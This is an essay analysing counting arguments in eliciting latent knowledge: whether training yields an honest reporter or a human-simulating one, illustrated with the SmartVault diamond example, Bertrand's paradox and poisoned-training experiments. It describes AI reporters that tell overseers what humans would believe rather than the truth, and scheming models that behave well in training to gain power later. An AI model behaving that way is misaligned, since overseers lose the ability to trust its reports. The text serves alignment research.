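# Counting arguments about honest and human-simulating reporters

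## What is a reporter, and why do correct labels not single out the honest one?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned about the world when the people training it cannot check the answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the problem its name and standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They distinguished between a system that reports what it represents internally and one that reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under several grades of oversight, still uses this distinction to describe the problem.

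A reporter learns from labels that humans supply, and an honest reporter and a human-simulating one can fit those labels equally well. One argument about which to expect is to count the possible reporters of each kind and predict the kind with more. This argument applies only if the labels don't already determine which kind training produces, and the 2021 example shows why they don't.

### The diamond and the camera

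The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor, a model of human judgment rates the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage is rated highly.

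Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or place a screen showing an untouched room in front of the lens. The predicted footage would look perfect, so the search would favour that sequence. More cameras would help against crude tricks, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to guard against the security system itself.

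The proposed alternative is to ask the system. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond *because* a thief is about to put up a screen, its internal computation must include information about the screen. A reporter is a model, or an extra output attached to the predictor, that reads this internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Humans have to train the reporter, and they can only label what they understand. The obvious plan is therefore to train it on easy questions, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant, and hope that it also answers the hard ones correctly.

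An earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, describes this hope as common among machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment. One reason for it is that a trading system that buys a stock because it expects a merger already holds the relevant information, and putting that information into words may be simple to learn. According to the same post, the rival strategy of predicting how a human would answer is also natural to learn, especially for a system whose main task already requires it to predict people.

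### Two reporters

To define the rivals precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables whose arrows point to it.

The predictor's net may contain anything from "Is the diamond in the room?" to the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor takes the footage so far and the actions as given, infers probable values for everything else, and reads off the future footage. The human's net consists of familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. When writing a label, the human watches the footage from before and after the actions, infers the rest, and answers using the variables the question is about.

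The honest reporter, which the 2021 report calls the direct translator, computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The honest reporter searches the predictor's position variables for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match.

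The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, from the predictor. It runs a copy of the human's inference on these, so it reports what the human would believe after watching the video, whereas the honest reporter reports what the human should believe given everything the predictor represents.

Christiano and colleagues also draw the contrast more precisely than in the diamond example, by writing both reporters as short programs for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor there holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. Humans see only the number of live cells in each 1000-by-1000 block, and think in terms of objects with typical sizes and movements. When asked whether an object is in some place, the honest reporter adds up the probability of every history in which the matching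 cell pattern occurs there. The human simulator turns each history into cell counts, works out what a human would infer from them, and averages over the histories.

### Equal loss on the easy questions

Take the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in three situations.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human's answer | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
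| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief puts up a screen between two camera frames and takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The lower two rows follow a comparison in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The footage is the same in both rows, so the human simulator must give the same answer for both. The honest reporter can tell them apart because it also reads the predictor's other variables.

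Now score the reporters. Write h(x) for the human's answer in situation x, and t(x) for the honest translation of what the predictor represents. If the loss is the share of n training labels that a reporter f gets wrong, then

L(f) = (number of training situations where f(x) ≠ h(x)) / n.

A perfect human simulator outputs h, the human's answer, so its loss is 0. The honest reporter's loss is the share of training situations where its answer, t, differs from h. If the questions are easy, the labels are correct and the predictor is right about them, that share is also 0. Adding more such questions leaves both losses at 0. A label would give the honest reporter a lower loss than the simulator only if it were correct where the simulated human is wrong, and that human cannot write such a label.

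### Looking for any case that fails

Perhaps someone better informed could write the labels. Christiano and colleagues test such ideas with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker then describes a way the predictor might work and a bad reporter that the strategy might produce in that case. The builder can reply that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would still find the honest reporter. If neither is true, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker's case must have a straightforward question, an unambiguously wrong answer, and a predictor that clearly represents the right answer.

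In one round, the builder has a trusted human operate the vault, try to fool the human observers, and write the labels afterwards. If the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits number 9, an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore fits the labels less well than the honest one. But the breaker can propose a reporter that makes the best inferences possible with human concepts, checks all hundred flaws, and fits the operator's labels too. That reporter fails later, on an attack that uses physics no human understands.

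The builder can answer that AI assistants will teach humans the physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower its loss, may learn some regularities with far less computation than it would take to explain them in a way humans can follow. With a fixed amount of computation, the predictor may still represent things that the assisted humans do not, and a simulator of the assisted humans fits every label they write. If humans instead adopt whatever world model predicts best, that model may have no variable for "diamond", and it is unclear how they would label anything except the footage.

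So better labellers help by pushing back the point at which the simulator starts to fail, but their labels still do not distinguish it from the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues conclude that something besides the labels has to favour the honest reporter, for instance a penalty on complicated or slow reporters.

The report defends its focus on the worst case on practical grounds. A strategy that works on AI of human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little time left to find another, and people can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The drawback of the method is that a counterexample only has to be possible. The strategy must not fail if the predictor works as the breaker describes, "regardless of how likely that is". The report says of the tie between the two reporters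 that "it's not obvious which one gradient descent would find", and treats that as reason enough for worry. That standard is sensible for designing a safeguard, but it doesn't estimate which reporter training will produce.

### What label errors do

For the two reporters to tie, the labels must also be free of systematic mistakes. If the human gets k of the n training questions wrong in a predictable way, the honest reporter's loss rises to k/n while the simulator's stays at 0. The simulator can learn that people are always fooled by a certain optical illusion, but it can't learn which labels someone will enter wrongly at random.

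Opinions differ on how much label error is too much. A comment under *a problem and three ideas*, another early post on the problem, maintains that the two losses must be exactly equal, since otherwise the policy that imitates humans wins wherever the labels are wrong. Christiano and colleagues argue instead that if training would pick the honest reporter from perfect labels, it would still do so with a sufficiently small number of errors. They illustrate this with a reporter that needs 10,000 examples, for which any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. If it needs a billion examples, the rate has to be around one in a billion.

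They think such rates may be within reach. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a human judges it unambiguously worse than some alternative, so that they don't penalise an honest answer for its unusual wording. AI critics could point out how a label might be mistaken, and the humans could then decline to judge the doubtful cases. Trainers could also search for the few labels with an outsized influence on the reporter's behaviour, and recheck or discard them.

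Both positions can be right because they start from different assumptions. The margin exists only if something other than the labels already favours the honest reporter. If training is neutral between the two reporters and minimises the loss exactly, one learnable error in the labels is enough for training to select the simulator.

### The 2026 theorems

The problem has also had a formal version since 2026, which uses causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net in which some variables are decisions made by an agent and others are utilities that score the outcome. The agent's policy determines how it decides given what it observes, and an optimal policy has the highest expected utility.

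Here the agent is asked about a variable Y and gives an answer D. An evaluator, who may be a human, forms a best guess E about Y, and the agent's utility is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of Y, and honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model of the world. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answer is also the truthful one, so correct feedback makes honesty an optimal policy, but it may not be the only one. An agent that always answers with the evaluator's best guess is an "evaluation simulator", of which the human simulator is a special case.

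Lemma 1 is about training in general. An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every training distribution. Suppose two utility functions have the same optimal policies throughout training, but under some other distribution every policy that is optimal for the unintended function scores very badly on the intended one. Then a training strategy that could output *any* robustly capable agent could output one that pursues the unintended function outside training. This is because an agent that is optimal for the unintended function everywhere is also optimal for the intended one during training, so the strategy could output it.

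Theorem 5.1 covers label errors. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some training question, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth, given what the agent can observe. For example, an engineer makes learnable mistakes by overlooking the same kind of bug in every program, but not by occasionally clicking the wrong button. With learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. Robust capability is a strict condition that requires the agent to be exactly optimal. The proof also determines the agent's answers only on the training distributions. An agent that copied the engineer's learnable mistakes there but answered honestly everywhere else would still count as dishonest.

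Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but wrong under at least one distribution outside it. A utility that rewards the most probable true answer and one that rewards agreeing with the evaluator then reward the same policies in training, but not outside it. Lemma 1 therefore implies that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents *may* output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

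The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the indifference premise. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either. The "may" in the conclusion comes from this premise, and the theorem adds a proof that the simulator is among the optimal agents even when every training label is correct. The premise describes the developers' ignorance and assigns no probabilities, so the theorem is equally compatible with a procedure that yields the simulator in every run and one that yields it once in a million runs. Developers with good evidence that their procedure favours honest agents would not satisfy the premise.

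The formal version has other limits:

- It covers questions about the values of variables, and leaves out questions about, say, what causes what.
- It assumes that the agent and the developers use the same set of variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. That sets aside the mismatch of concepts that Christiano and colleagues consider central. It also means that the tie does not depend on translation being difficult.
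- Theorem 5.1 holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, provided that the best policy depends on the state of the environment and that the agent's answer affects nothing except its score.
- It offers no solution to ELK.

One way to address the ambiguity is to stop treating human statements as the correct answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design whose training data record most human text as events of the form "this author wrote X". "X is true" is then a separate hidden variable that may help explain why the author wrote it. A user can ask about X directly, but in most domains nobody observes that variable. The design assumes that facts explain many people's statements more compactly than the alternatives do, and Bengio and colleagues say this still needs empirical validation. They also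 concede that ELK is "not fully resolved", because a system could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

At least two reporters therefore fit the correct labels, and neither the worst-case game nor the theorems establish how likely training is to produce each one. Concluding that training will probably produce the human simulator requires a further premise about how training selects among the reporters that fit.

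## What does the counting argument claim, and what is being counted?

The counting argument supplies that premise by assuming that training produces each kind of reporter about as often as its numbers would suggest. Writers on ELK have stated parts of the argument. Put together, the parts give this version:

1. Many functions fit the training labels. A function here is a complete assignment of answers to situations, regardless of how a reporter computes them, and the labels settle only some of those answers.
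2. Among the functions that fit, those of human simulators greatly outnumber those of honest reporters.
3. Training selects among the fitting functions roughly in proportion to number. If one kind makes up 90% of them, training produces that kind about 90% of the time.
4. Training will therefore probably produce a human simulator.

Suppose N functions fit, of which S are human simulators and H are honest reporters. Taken literally, step 3 gives a simulator a probability of S/N and an honest reporter H/N. Step 4 then holds only if S is more than half of N, which is a stronger condition than S being much larger than H. If a million functions fit, and 100 are simulators and one is an honest reporter, training is 100 times as likely to produce a simulator as an honest reporter, but it would almost certainly produce neither.

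Step 3 is contentious because it gives every fitting function the same weight. Even someone who accepts equal weights has to decide what counts as a simulator, and S and H depend heavily on that decision.

### Ten questions and sixteen functions

Suppose a reporter has to answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in ten situations. Situations 1 to 6 are easy, and humans have labelled them correctly. In situations 7 to 10, a thief has taken the diamond but the footage still shows it. The true answer is "no" each time, but a person watching the footage would say "yes". The predictor represents the theft in each case.

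Without labels there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible functions. The labels fix six answers, which leaves 2^4 = 16 functions. One answers "no" in all four hard situations, as the honest reporter does, and another answers "yes" in all four, as a simulator of this person does. The other 14 mix the two answers, such as by reporting the theft in situations 7 and 9 but not in 8 and 10.

If training picked one of the 16 functions at random, the honest reporter and the exact simulator would each have a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. The remaining 88% would go to the other 14 functions, each of which differs in at least one case from the truth and in at least one case from the person's beliefs. Counting all 16 equally therefore predicts that training will probably produce one of these 14, and that the honest reporter and the simulator are equally likely.

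The counts stay equal with more questions. With 20 hard questions, over a million functions fit, but still only one gives the true answer every time and only one always matches the person. The counts also stay equal under a looser definition. If a reporter may deviate on one of the four hard questions, five functions count as nearly honest, five as near-simulators and six as neither. This happens because reversing all four hard answers turns each fitting function into another fitting function and swaps the honest reporter with the simulator. If the person were right about some of the hard questions, reversing only the answers to the questions the person gets wrong would have the same effect.

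So a plain count of answers can't favour human belief over truth. Step 2 holds only if there are several simulators for every honest reporter.

### Whose beliefs does the simulator copy?

There can be several, because "what a human would believe" depends on the human. In the builder-breaker game, Christiano and colleagues meet each improvement in the labels with a more sophisticated bad reporter. Their sequence contains at least four simulators, if a human with AI help counts separately from a reporter that reasons as well as possible with everything such a human could understand:

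- A careless observer watches the footage and misses any camera flaw that doesn't come to mind.
- A careful observer checks for every flaw that a human could think of.
- An observer with AI help also knows whatever physics AI assistants have managed to teach.
- The best available inference starts from the largest model of the world that humans could come to understand within the computing budget, and draws conclusions from it that the assisted observer would miss.

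Now suppose the four thefts are increasingly subtle. In situation 7, the thief exploits a camera flaw that only a careful observer would check for. Detecting the theft in situation 8 requires physics that AI assistants can teach. In situation 9, the assisted observer has all the necessary concepts but doesn't put them together, and in situation 10, the thief uses physics that no human could learn within the budget.

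| Reporter | Situation 7 | Situation 8 | Situation 9 | Situation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of a careless observer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulator of a careful observer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulator of an observer with AI help | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best inference humans could understand | No | No | No | Yes |
| Honest reporter | No | No | No | No |

All five reporters fit the six easy labels, so simulators now outnumber honest reporters by four to one. Christiano and colleagues point out that perfect inference is not feasible even with human concepts, since it could require working out the plain text of an encrypted message. The "best available" inference therefore comes in degrees, and each level of effort could define another simulator.

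But a sequence like this grows slowly. With 20 hard situations ordered by subtlety, there would be 20 simulators, one honest reporter and 1,048,555 other functions that fit. Under equal weights, the simulators together would be 20 times as likely as the honest reporter, but still very unlikely.

The lead also shrinks as the labels improve. If the labelers can detect the subtler thefts, they can label those situations correctly too, and each new label excludes one simulator.

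| Hard situations with correct labels | Functions that fit | Simulators | Honest reporters | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 and 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the end the honest reporter is tied with the most sophisticated simulator, and Christiano and colleagues find these two the hardest to separate. In this example the simulators never make up more than half of the functions that fit. They succeed in the worst-case game because one surviving bad reporter is enough, however many others the labels have excluded.

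### Hybrids, guesses and hidden copies

Some bad reporters follow human belief only part of the time. Christiano and colleagues describe one that saves computation by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, so the reporter answers "yes" even though the theft may still happen. In situations without such a shortcut, it may translate honestly.

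One could define a hybrid for every non-empty set of hard situations, as a reporter that follows the careless observer in those situations and answers honestly in the rest. With four situations, there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 such functions, counting the one that follows the observer everywhere. Those are all the fitting functions except the honest one. The 14 that looked like noise now count as hybrids, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, and in these situations the careless observer gives it.

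The noise returns when the question has more possible answers. If the question is "Where is the diamond?" and the allowed answers are "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", then 3^4 = 81 functions fit the easy labels. One is honest, 15 give the observer's belief in at least one hard situation and the truth in the rest, and the remaining 65 give at least one answer that is neither true nor what the observer believes.

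A function specifies only a reporter's answers, so counting functions can't distinguish a reporter that simulates human reasoning from one that reaches the same answers by an arbitrary rule. Counting programs would distinguish them. However, the Alignment Research Center notes that any reporter has more complicated, obfuscated versions that nobody can easily adapt to another task. This is true of honest reporters as well as simulators, so there are unlimited programs of both kinds, and comparing them requires a limit on length or a rule for weighting longer programs.

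Many more simulators are possible for questions on which the human has no opinion. In its review of proposals for ELK, the Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed. The reporter picks a world at random from those a human would consider possible after seeing the footage, and answers as if that world were the real one. Different ways of using the seed give different functions. The labels don't rule these functions out, because a human who doesn't know the answer can't write a label.

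Suppose there are six extra questions of this kind, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and that their answers are independent of one another. Then 2^10 = 1,024 functions fit the labels. Each of the four simulators has 2^6 = 64 versions, for a total of 256. The honest reporter still has one version, provided that the predictor represents all six answers. The ratio of simulators to honest reporters is now 256 to 1, and a few dozen more questions would bring it into the trillions.

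This is probably the best way to justify "greatly outnumber", but it doesn't establish the conclusion in step 4. The 256 simulators are a quarter of the functions that fit, just as the four were a quarter of 16. The other 767 are neither honest nor consistent with what any of the four observers would believe. The extra questions add simulators and other dishonest functions, but there is still only one honest reporter. It is also debatable whether a reporter that guesses is a human simulator, since a person who had seen the same footage would say "I don't know".

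### Variants of the honest reporter

The comparison so far has allowed only one honest function, but honest reporters can also differ. If the thief cuts the diamond in half and leaves one piece on the pedestal, two reporters could both translate the predictor's knowledge faithfully and still disagree about whether the diamond is there, because it is unclear whether half of it counts as "the diamond".

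Christiano and colleagues count only unambiguously wrong answers as failures. By that standard, reporters that differ only on borderline cases are all honest.

Intermediate probabilities create more variants. If the predictor puts the chance of a theft at 60%, a reporter that can answer only "yes" or "no" needs a cut-off, and either answer could be a reasonable summary.

If we add two borderline questions to the original ten and leave out the questions on which humans have no opinion, 64 functions fit, and four of them are honest. If each of the four imagined observers has a settled view of both borderline cases, there are also four simulators. If simulators may answer the borderline cases either way, there are 16, and they again outnumber the honest functions four to one. More generally, b borderline questions multiply H by 2^b, and they multiply S by the same factor if simulators may also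 answer them either way.

It seems fair to treat both kinds alike, in which case the borderline questions don't affect the ratio. On the clear questions, honest reporters must agree with one another if the predictor represents the answers, while wrong reporters can be wrong in many ways. But this asymmetry favours wrong reporters of every sort. With equal weights, it supports the conclusion that training will probably produce a dishonest reporter. Concluding that it will produce a human simulator also requires a reason to think that the errors follow human beliefs.

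### Who has argued this way?

In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues write that "many different reporters will receive a good loss" and that some of them will behave badly outside the training distribution. They don't say that the bad reporters outnumber the good ones, so the report doesn't make the counting argument. They also leave open whether gradient descent would find the honest reporter or the human simulator.

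Their method gives them no reason to count. The breaker wins by describing one dishonest reporter that fits the labels and that training might produce, and describing more would not improve the result. For the counting argument, dishonest reporters of a particular kind must account for most of the probability among reporters that fit the labels. One example shows that a bad reporter exists, but gives almost no evidence of how likely it is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves only that a simulator may result when the labels are correct.

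Other comparisons also involve just two candidates. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* compares two models that share a world model and draw the same deductions from it. The honest one translates the relevant deductions into natural language, while the other searches for deductions about what a human would say and repeats those.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, comes closer to a counting argument. It imagines training a language model to reject superstitions about broken mirrors and cracks in the pavement. The model might learn to answer every question, even one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket, by saying that nothing will happen and that anyone who disagrees is superstitious. More varied examples would exclude that rule, but the model might instead learn to give the most popular answer on Quora, a question-and-answer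 site. The essay stresses how many rules could fit the examples. But it also compares just two rules, telling the truth and telling people what they believe. If the labels contain no mistakes, it expects the AI to choose between the two rules for inscrutable reasons "or just flip a coin", which would give each rule an equal chance however many variants it has.

Later forum posts add candidates. According to one, many reporters could answer every question a human can, even though they don't reason exactly as humans do. They work out answers without using the predictor's knowledge, and they fail on harder questions. According to the post, training will probably produce such a reporter if it is simpler to learn than one that translates the predictor's knowledge, so this prediction doesn't depend on how many such reporters there are.

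Another post describes training as a search for an interpretation of the predictor's internal state that makes the teacher's answers true. Besides the intended interpretation, there may be many scrambled ones, such as one that matches the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. The author expects more scrambled interpretations when the predictor is large compared with the set of answers, and expects additional answers to rule out many of them. Scrambled interpretations need not reproduce human beliefs on hard questions, so this argument supports the claim that there are many bad reporters more clearly than the claim that there are many human simulators.

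One reply about the 2021 report uses random selection as a thought experiment. It describes drawing reporters from a giant barrel, throwing back any that make a mistake in training, and keeping the first that doesn't. If all reporters in the barrel are equally likely to be drawn, this procedure satisfies step 3 exactly. But according to the same reply, gradient descent does not work this way. The barrel illustrates the worst case, and the builder still has to show that training won't find the bad reporter.

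A comment on the Alignment Research Center's prize results comes closest to stating the counting argument outright. Another reader had proposed training many reporters, testing them on unusual inputs, and treating the outliers as probably honest, on the assumption that training produces honest reporters less often. According to the comment, there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator so that it behaves differently outside training, so the simulators would form many small clusters and an outlier would probably be another simulator.

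That is the second step of the argument, stated with confidence, but the commenter also assumes that each of these variants is *individually* more likely than all honest reporters put together. On that assumption, one simulator would be enough to make simulation more likely than honesty, and the exponential number of variants only makes it more so. None of these writers says that simulators are more likely because there are more of them, so the four-step argument is a reconstruction from their separate claims.

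## Can every function that fits the labels be treated as equally likely?

Step 3 of the counting argument assumes that training is equally likely to produce any function that fits the labels. The best-known objection to this step comes from a debate about a different danger, scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether this might happen. One argument that it will is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme and still score well, while a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals. According to this argument, there are therefore "more" schemers, so training will probably select one.

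*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, February 2024) disputes the inference from "more numerous" to "more likely". Carlsmith had put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans and trained by standard methods, while Belrose and Pope put it at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their objection applies to reporters because step 3 uses the same reasoning. Some of their other reasons for doubting scheming don't apply. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. A human simulator follows the same rule on easy and hard questions, so it doesn't need to make such a change.

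### The same argument applied to addition

Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument. A network must compute a fairly specific function to get new examples right, but it can do almost anything on new examples and still fit its training data. Functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere therefore outnumber those that generalise. By this argument, training should produce a network that overfits.

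They put numbers on this with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, who trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on four-digit addition. Each of the two numbers can take 10,000 values, which gives 10,000² = 100 million problems. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions from problems to answers is

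19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

A training set of 992 problems fixes 992 of the answers and leaves

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

functions that fit it perfectly. If training picked one of these at random, each remaining answer would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right. The network would solve about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 problems, or 0.005%. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of fitting functions that solve more than half of them, but their software rounded it to zero. Using logarithms, it is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

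Real networks do generalise on this task. Caballero and colleagues averaged performance over more than 1,000 training runs at each training set size, from 144 to 1,008 problems. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 problems, about one in 240,000 of all possible problems.

For addition, functions that overfit are overwhelmingly more common than those that generalise, as the argument assumes, but its conclusion is still false. The mistake must therefore be giving each function the same weight. Equal weights also imply that larger networks do worse on new data, because they can compute more functions and most of those are bad. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse if the training settings are adjusted to the width.

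The same argument applies to questions that don't involve addition. If we remove the label from situation 6, an easy one among the previous section's ten questions about the diamond, 32 functions fit the five remaining labels. Half of them answer situation 6 correctly, so if all 32 are equally likely, the chance of a correct answer is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a million labels on other questions, because every combination of answers to the unlabelled questions would remain equally common.

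Huemer (2009) points out in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* that if a process yields either A or B, and every sequence of outcomes is equally probable, then the chance of another A is still 1/2 after any number of A's in a row, as with a coin known to be fair. Likewise, if every function is equally likely, the training examples give no information about new cases. Anyone who takes step 3 literally should therefore expect a trained reporter to do no better than chance on every new question, including the easy ones.

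### Networks trained to fail

A defender of equal weights could reply that networks cannot compute the bad functions, so nobody should have counted them. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had already shown that they can. The group, which included Tom Goldstein, "poisoned" the training of some networks by rewarding them for mistakes on a second set of examples. Their loss was

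L(θ) = (1 − β) × (average of −log p(x, y) over the training set) + β × (average of −log[1 − p(x, y)] over the poison set).

Here θ is the network's weights, and p(x, y) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y for example x. The first term is small when the network gets the training examples right, and the second when it gets the poison examples wrong. The poison factor β is the fraction of each training batch that comes from the poison set. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero.

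One task was to sort points in a spiral pattern into two classes. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new points. The poisoned networks fitted the training points almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Huang and colleagues also started the poisoned training from many stages of an ordinary training run and found a bad solution close to each.

They repeated the comparison on photographs of house numbers, giving both networks the same architecture and starting weights. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but on new images the ordinary network scored 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%.

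Bad solutions therefore exist near the path that training takes, but ordinary training does not find them. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to good solutions occupying much larger regions of weight space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) extended the poisoning test to handwritten digits and small photographs, and the poisoned solutions again typically occupied far smaller regions.

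The good results may not fully carry over to reporters, because they depend partly on where training starts. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes starting weights, constructed using only unlabelled training data, from which ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches bad solutions. A reporter built from a trained predictor starts from weights that earlier training has shaped.

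Ordinary training can also miss *good* solutions. Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits fitted a 1% sample of that data and did far better on new digits than networks trained on the sample alone. But training on the sample never produced networks like them. An honest reporter fits the easy labels, but training may likewise rarely find it without labels for harder questions.

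### How regrouping changes the probabilities

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when we know of no reason to favour one over another. They argue that it works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Even for dice, the principle fails when applied to orientations in space instead of faces, because it implies that dice would often come to rest on a corner.

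The classic illustration is Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle of radius 1 has sides of length √3. If we draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random, how likely is it to be longer than √3?

- **Choose two random endpoints.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The three corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
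- **Choose a random distance from the centre.** Pick a radius, pick a point on it at distance d from the centre, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. By Pythagoras the chord has length 2√(1 − d²), which is more than √3 when d is less than 1/2. If all distances from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
- **Choose a random midpoint.** Pick any point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is again longer than √3 if the point lies within 1/2 of the centre. That inner disc has area π/4 and the whole disc has area π, so the probability is 1/4.

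Each answer is correct for one way of drawing the chord. If we don't know how the chord is drawn, we have no reason to prefer any of them.

Reporters raise the same difficulty. In the earlier example with four hard situations and four simulators, the probabilities depend on what we treat as equally likely:

| What gets equal probability | Honest reporter | The four simulators together | Neither |
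|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 16 functions | 1/16 | 1/4 | 11/16 |
| Each number of correct hard answers, from 0 to 4 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 7/15 |
| Each of the three kinds: honest, simulator, neither | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each of the five named reporters | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| Each of two strategies: translate or simulate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The second row divides the probability equally among the five possible scores, then divides each score's share equally among the functions with that score. The honest reporter's probability varies from 1/16 to 1/2 across the rows, although nothing about the reporters or the labels has changed. A simulator is more likely than not in only one row, and that row includes only the reporters on a list of five.

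### What would be basic for a reporter?

Many philosophers respond to such paradoxes by rejecting the principle of indifference. Huemer instead restricts it, assigning equal probabilities only at the most basic level of explanation. Causes are more basic than their effects, for instance, and parts are more basic than wholes.

In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag in which every marble is red, blue or green, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Counting the lamp's states gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while counting the colours gives 1/3. The second answer seems right because the colour determines the lamp's state and the lamp doesn't affect the colour.

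Like the lamp, a reporter's answers come at the end of a chain of causes. They result from the reporter's trained weights, which result from the starting weights, the training data, the order of the examples and the training procedure. On Huemer's view, it is therefore a mistake to spread probability equally over complete sets of answers. The same goes for the five named reporters, since a name like "simulator of a careless observer" describes a pattern in the answers.

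Developers usually choose the distributions from which they draw the starting weights and the order of examples, so there is little need to assume that all starting points are equally likely. The probability of an honest reporter is then the share of those draws from which training produces one. This number is well defined, but nobody can find it by listing functions, because it depends on what training does with each draw.

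Counting observers would make more sense if a trained reporter contained a separate component that specified whose view to report, such as "the predictor", "a careless observer" or "an expert with AI help", and the rest of the network produced answers to match. That component's contents would then cause the answers, and most of the possible contents would specify a human observer.

Carlsmith discusses a similar picture for scheming, with a replaceable "goal slot" and separate machinery that pursues whatever goal the slot contains. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's principle, but they point out that it would support counting goals only if goals were more basic than behaviour. They doubt that training produces a goal slot. Keeping machinery that could serve any goal takes a lot of resources, and a network trained as a whole for one task usually does better with specialised parts.

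That reply is probably less decisive for reporters. A predictor that has learned to model many kinds of people already has some of the machinery for reporting their views. But even if a reporter had such a slot, training would determine what went into it, and we couldn't tell from the number of possible entries how often training would choose each one.

Huemer admits that we often don't know the most basic level. He suggests using the most basic level we know of and revising the probabilities if we discover a deeper one. For neural networks, that advice favors studying the training process over counting functions.

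### Does the choice of measure matter?

Supporters of counting can accept all this and still reply that the choice of measure makes little difference. A measure assigns a weight to each set of possibilities. If simulators had most of the weight under every reasonable measure, we wouldn't need to know which one is right.

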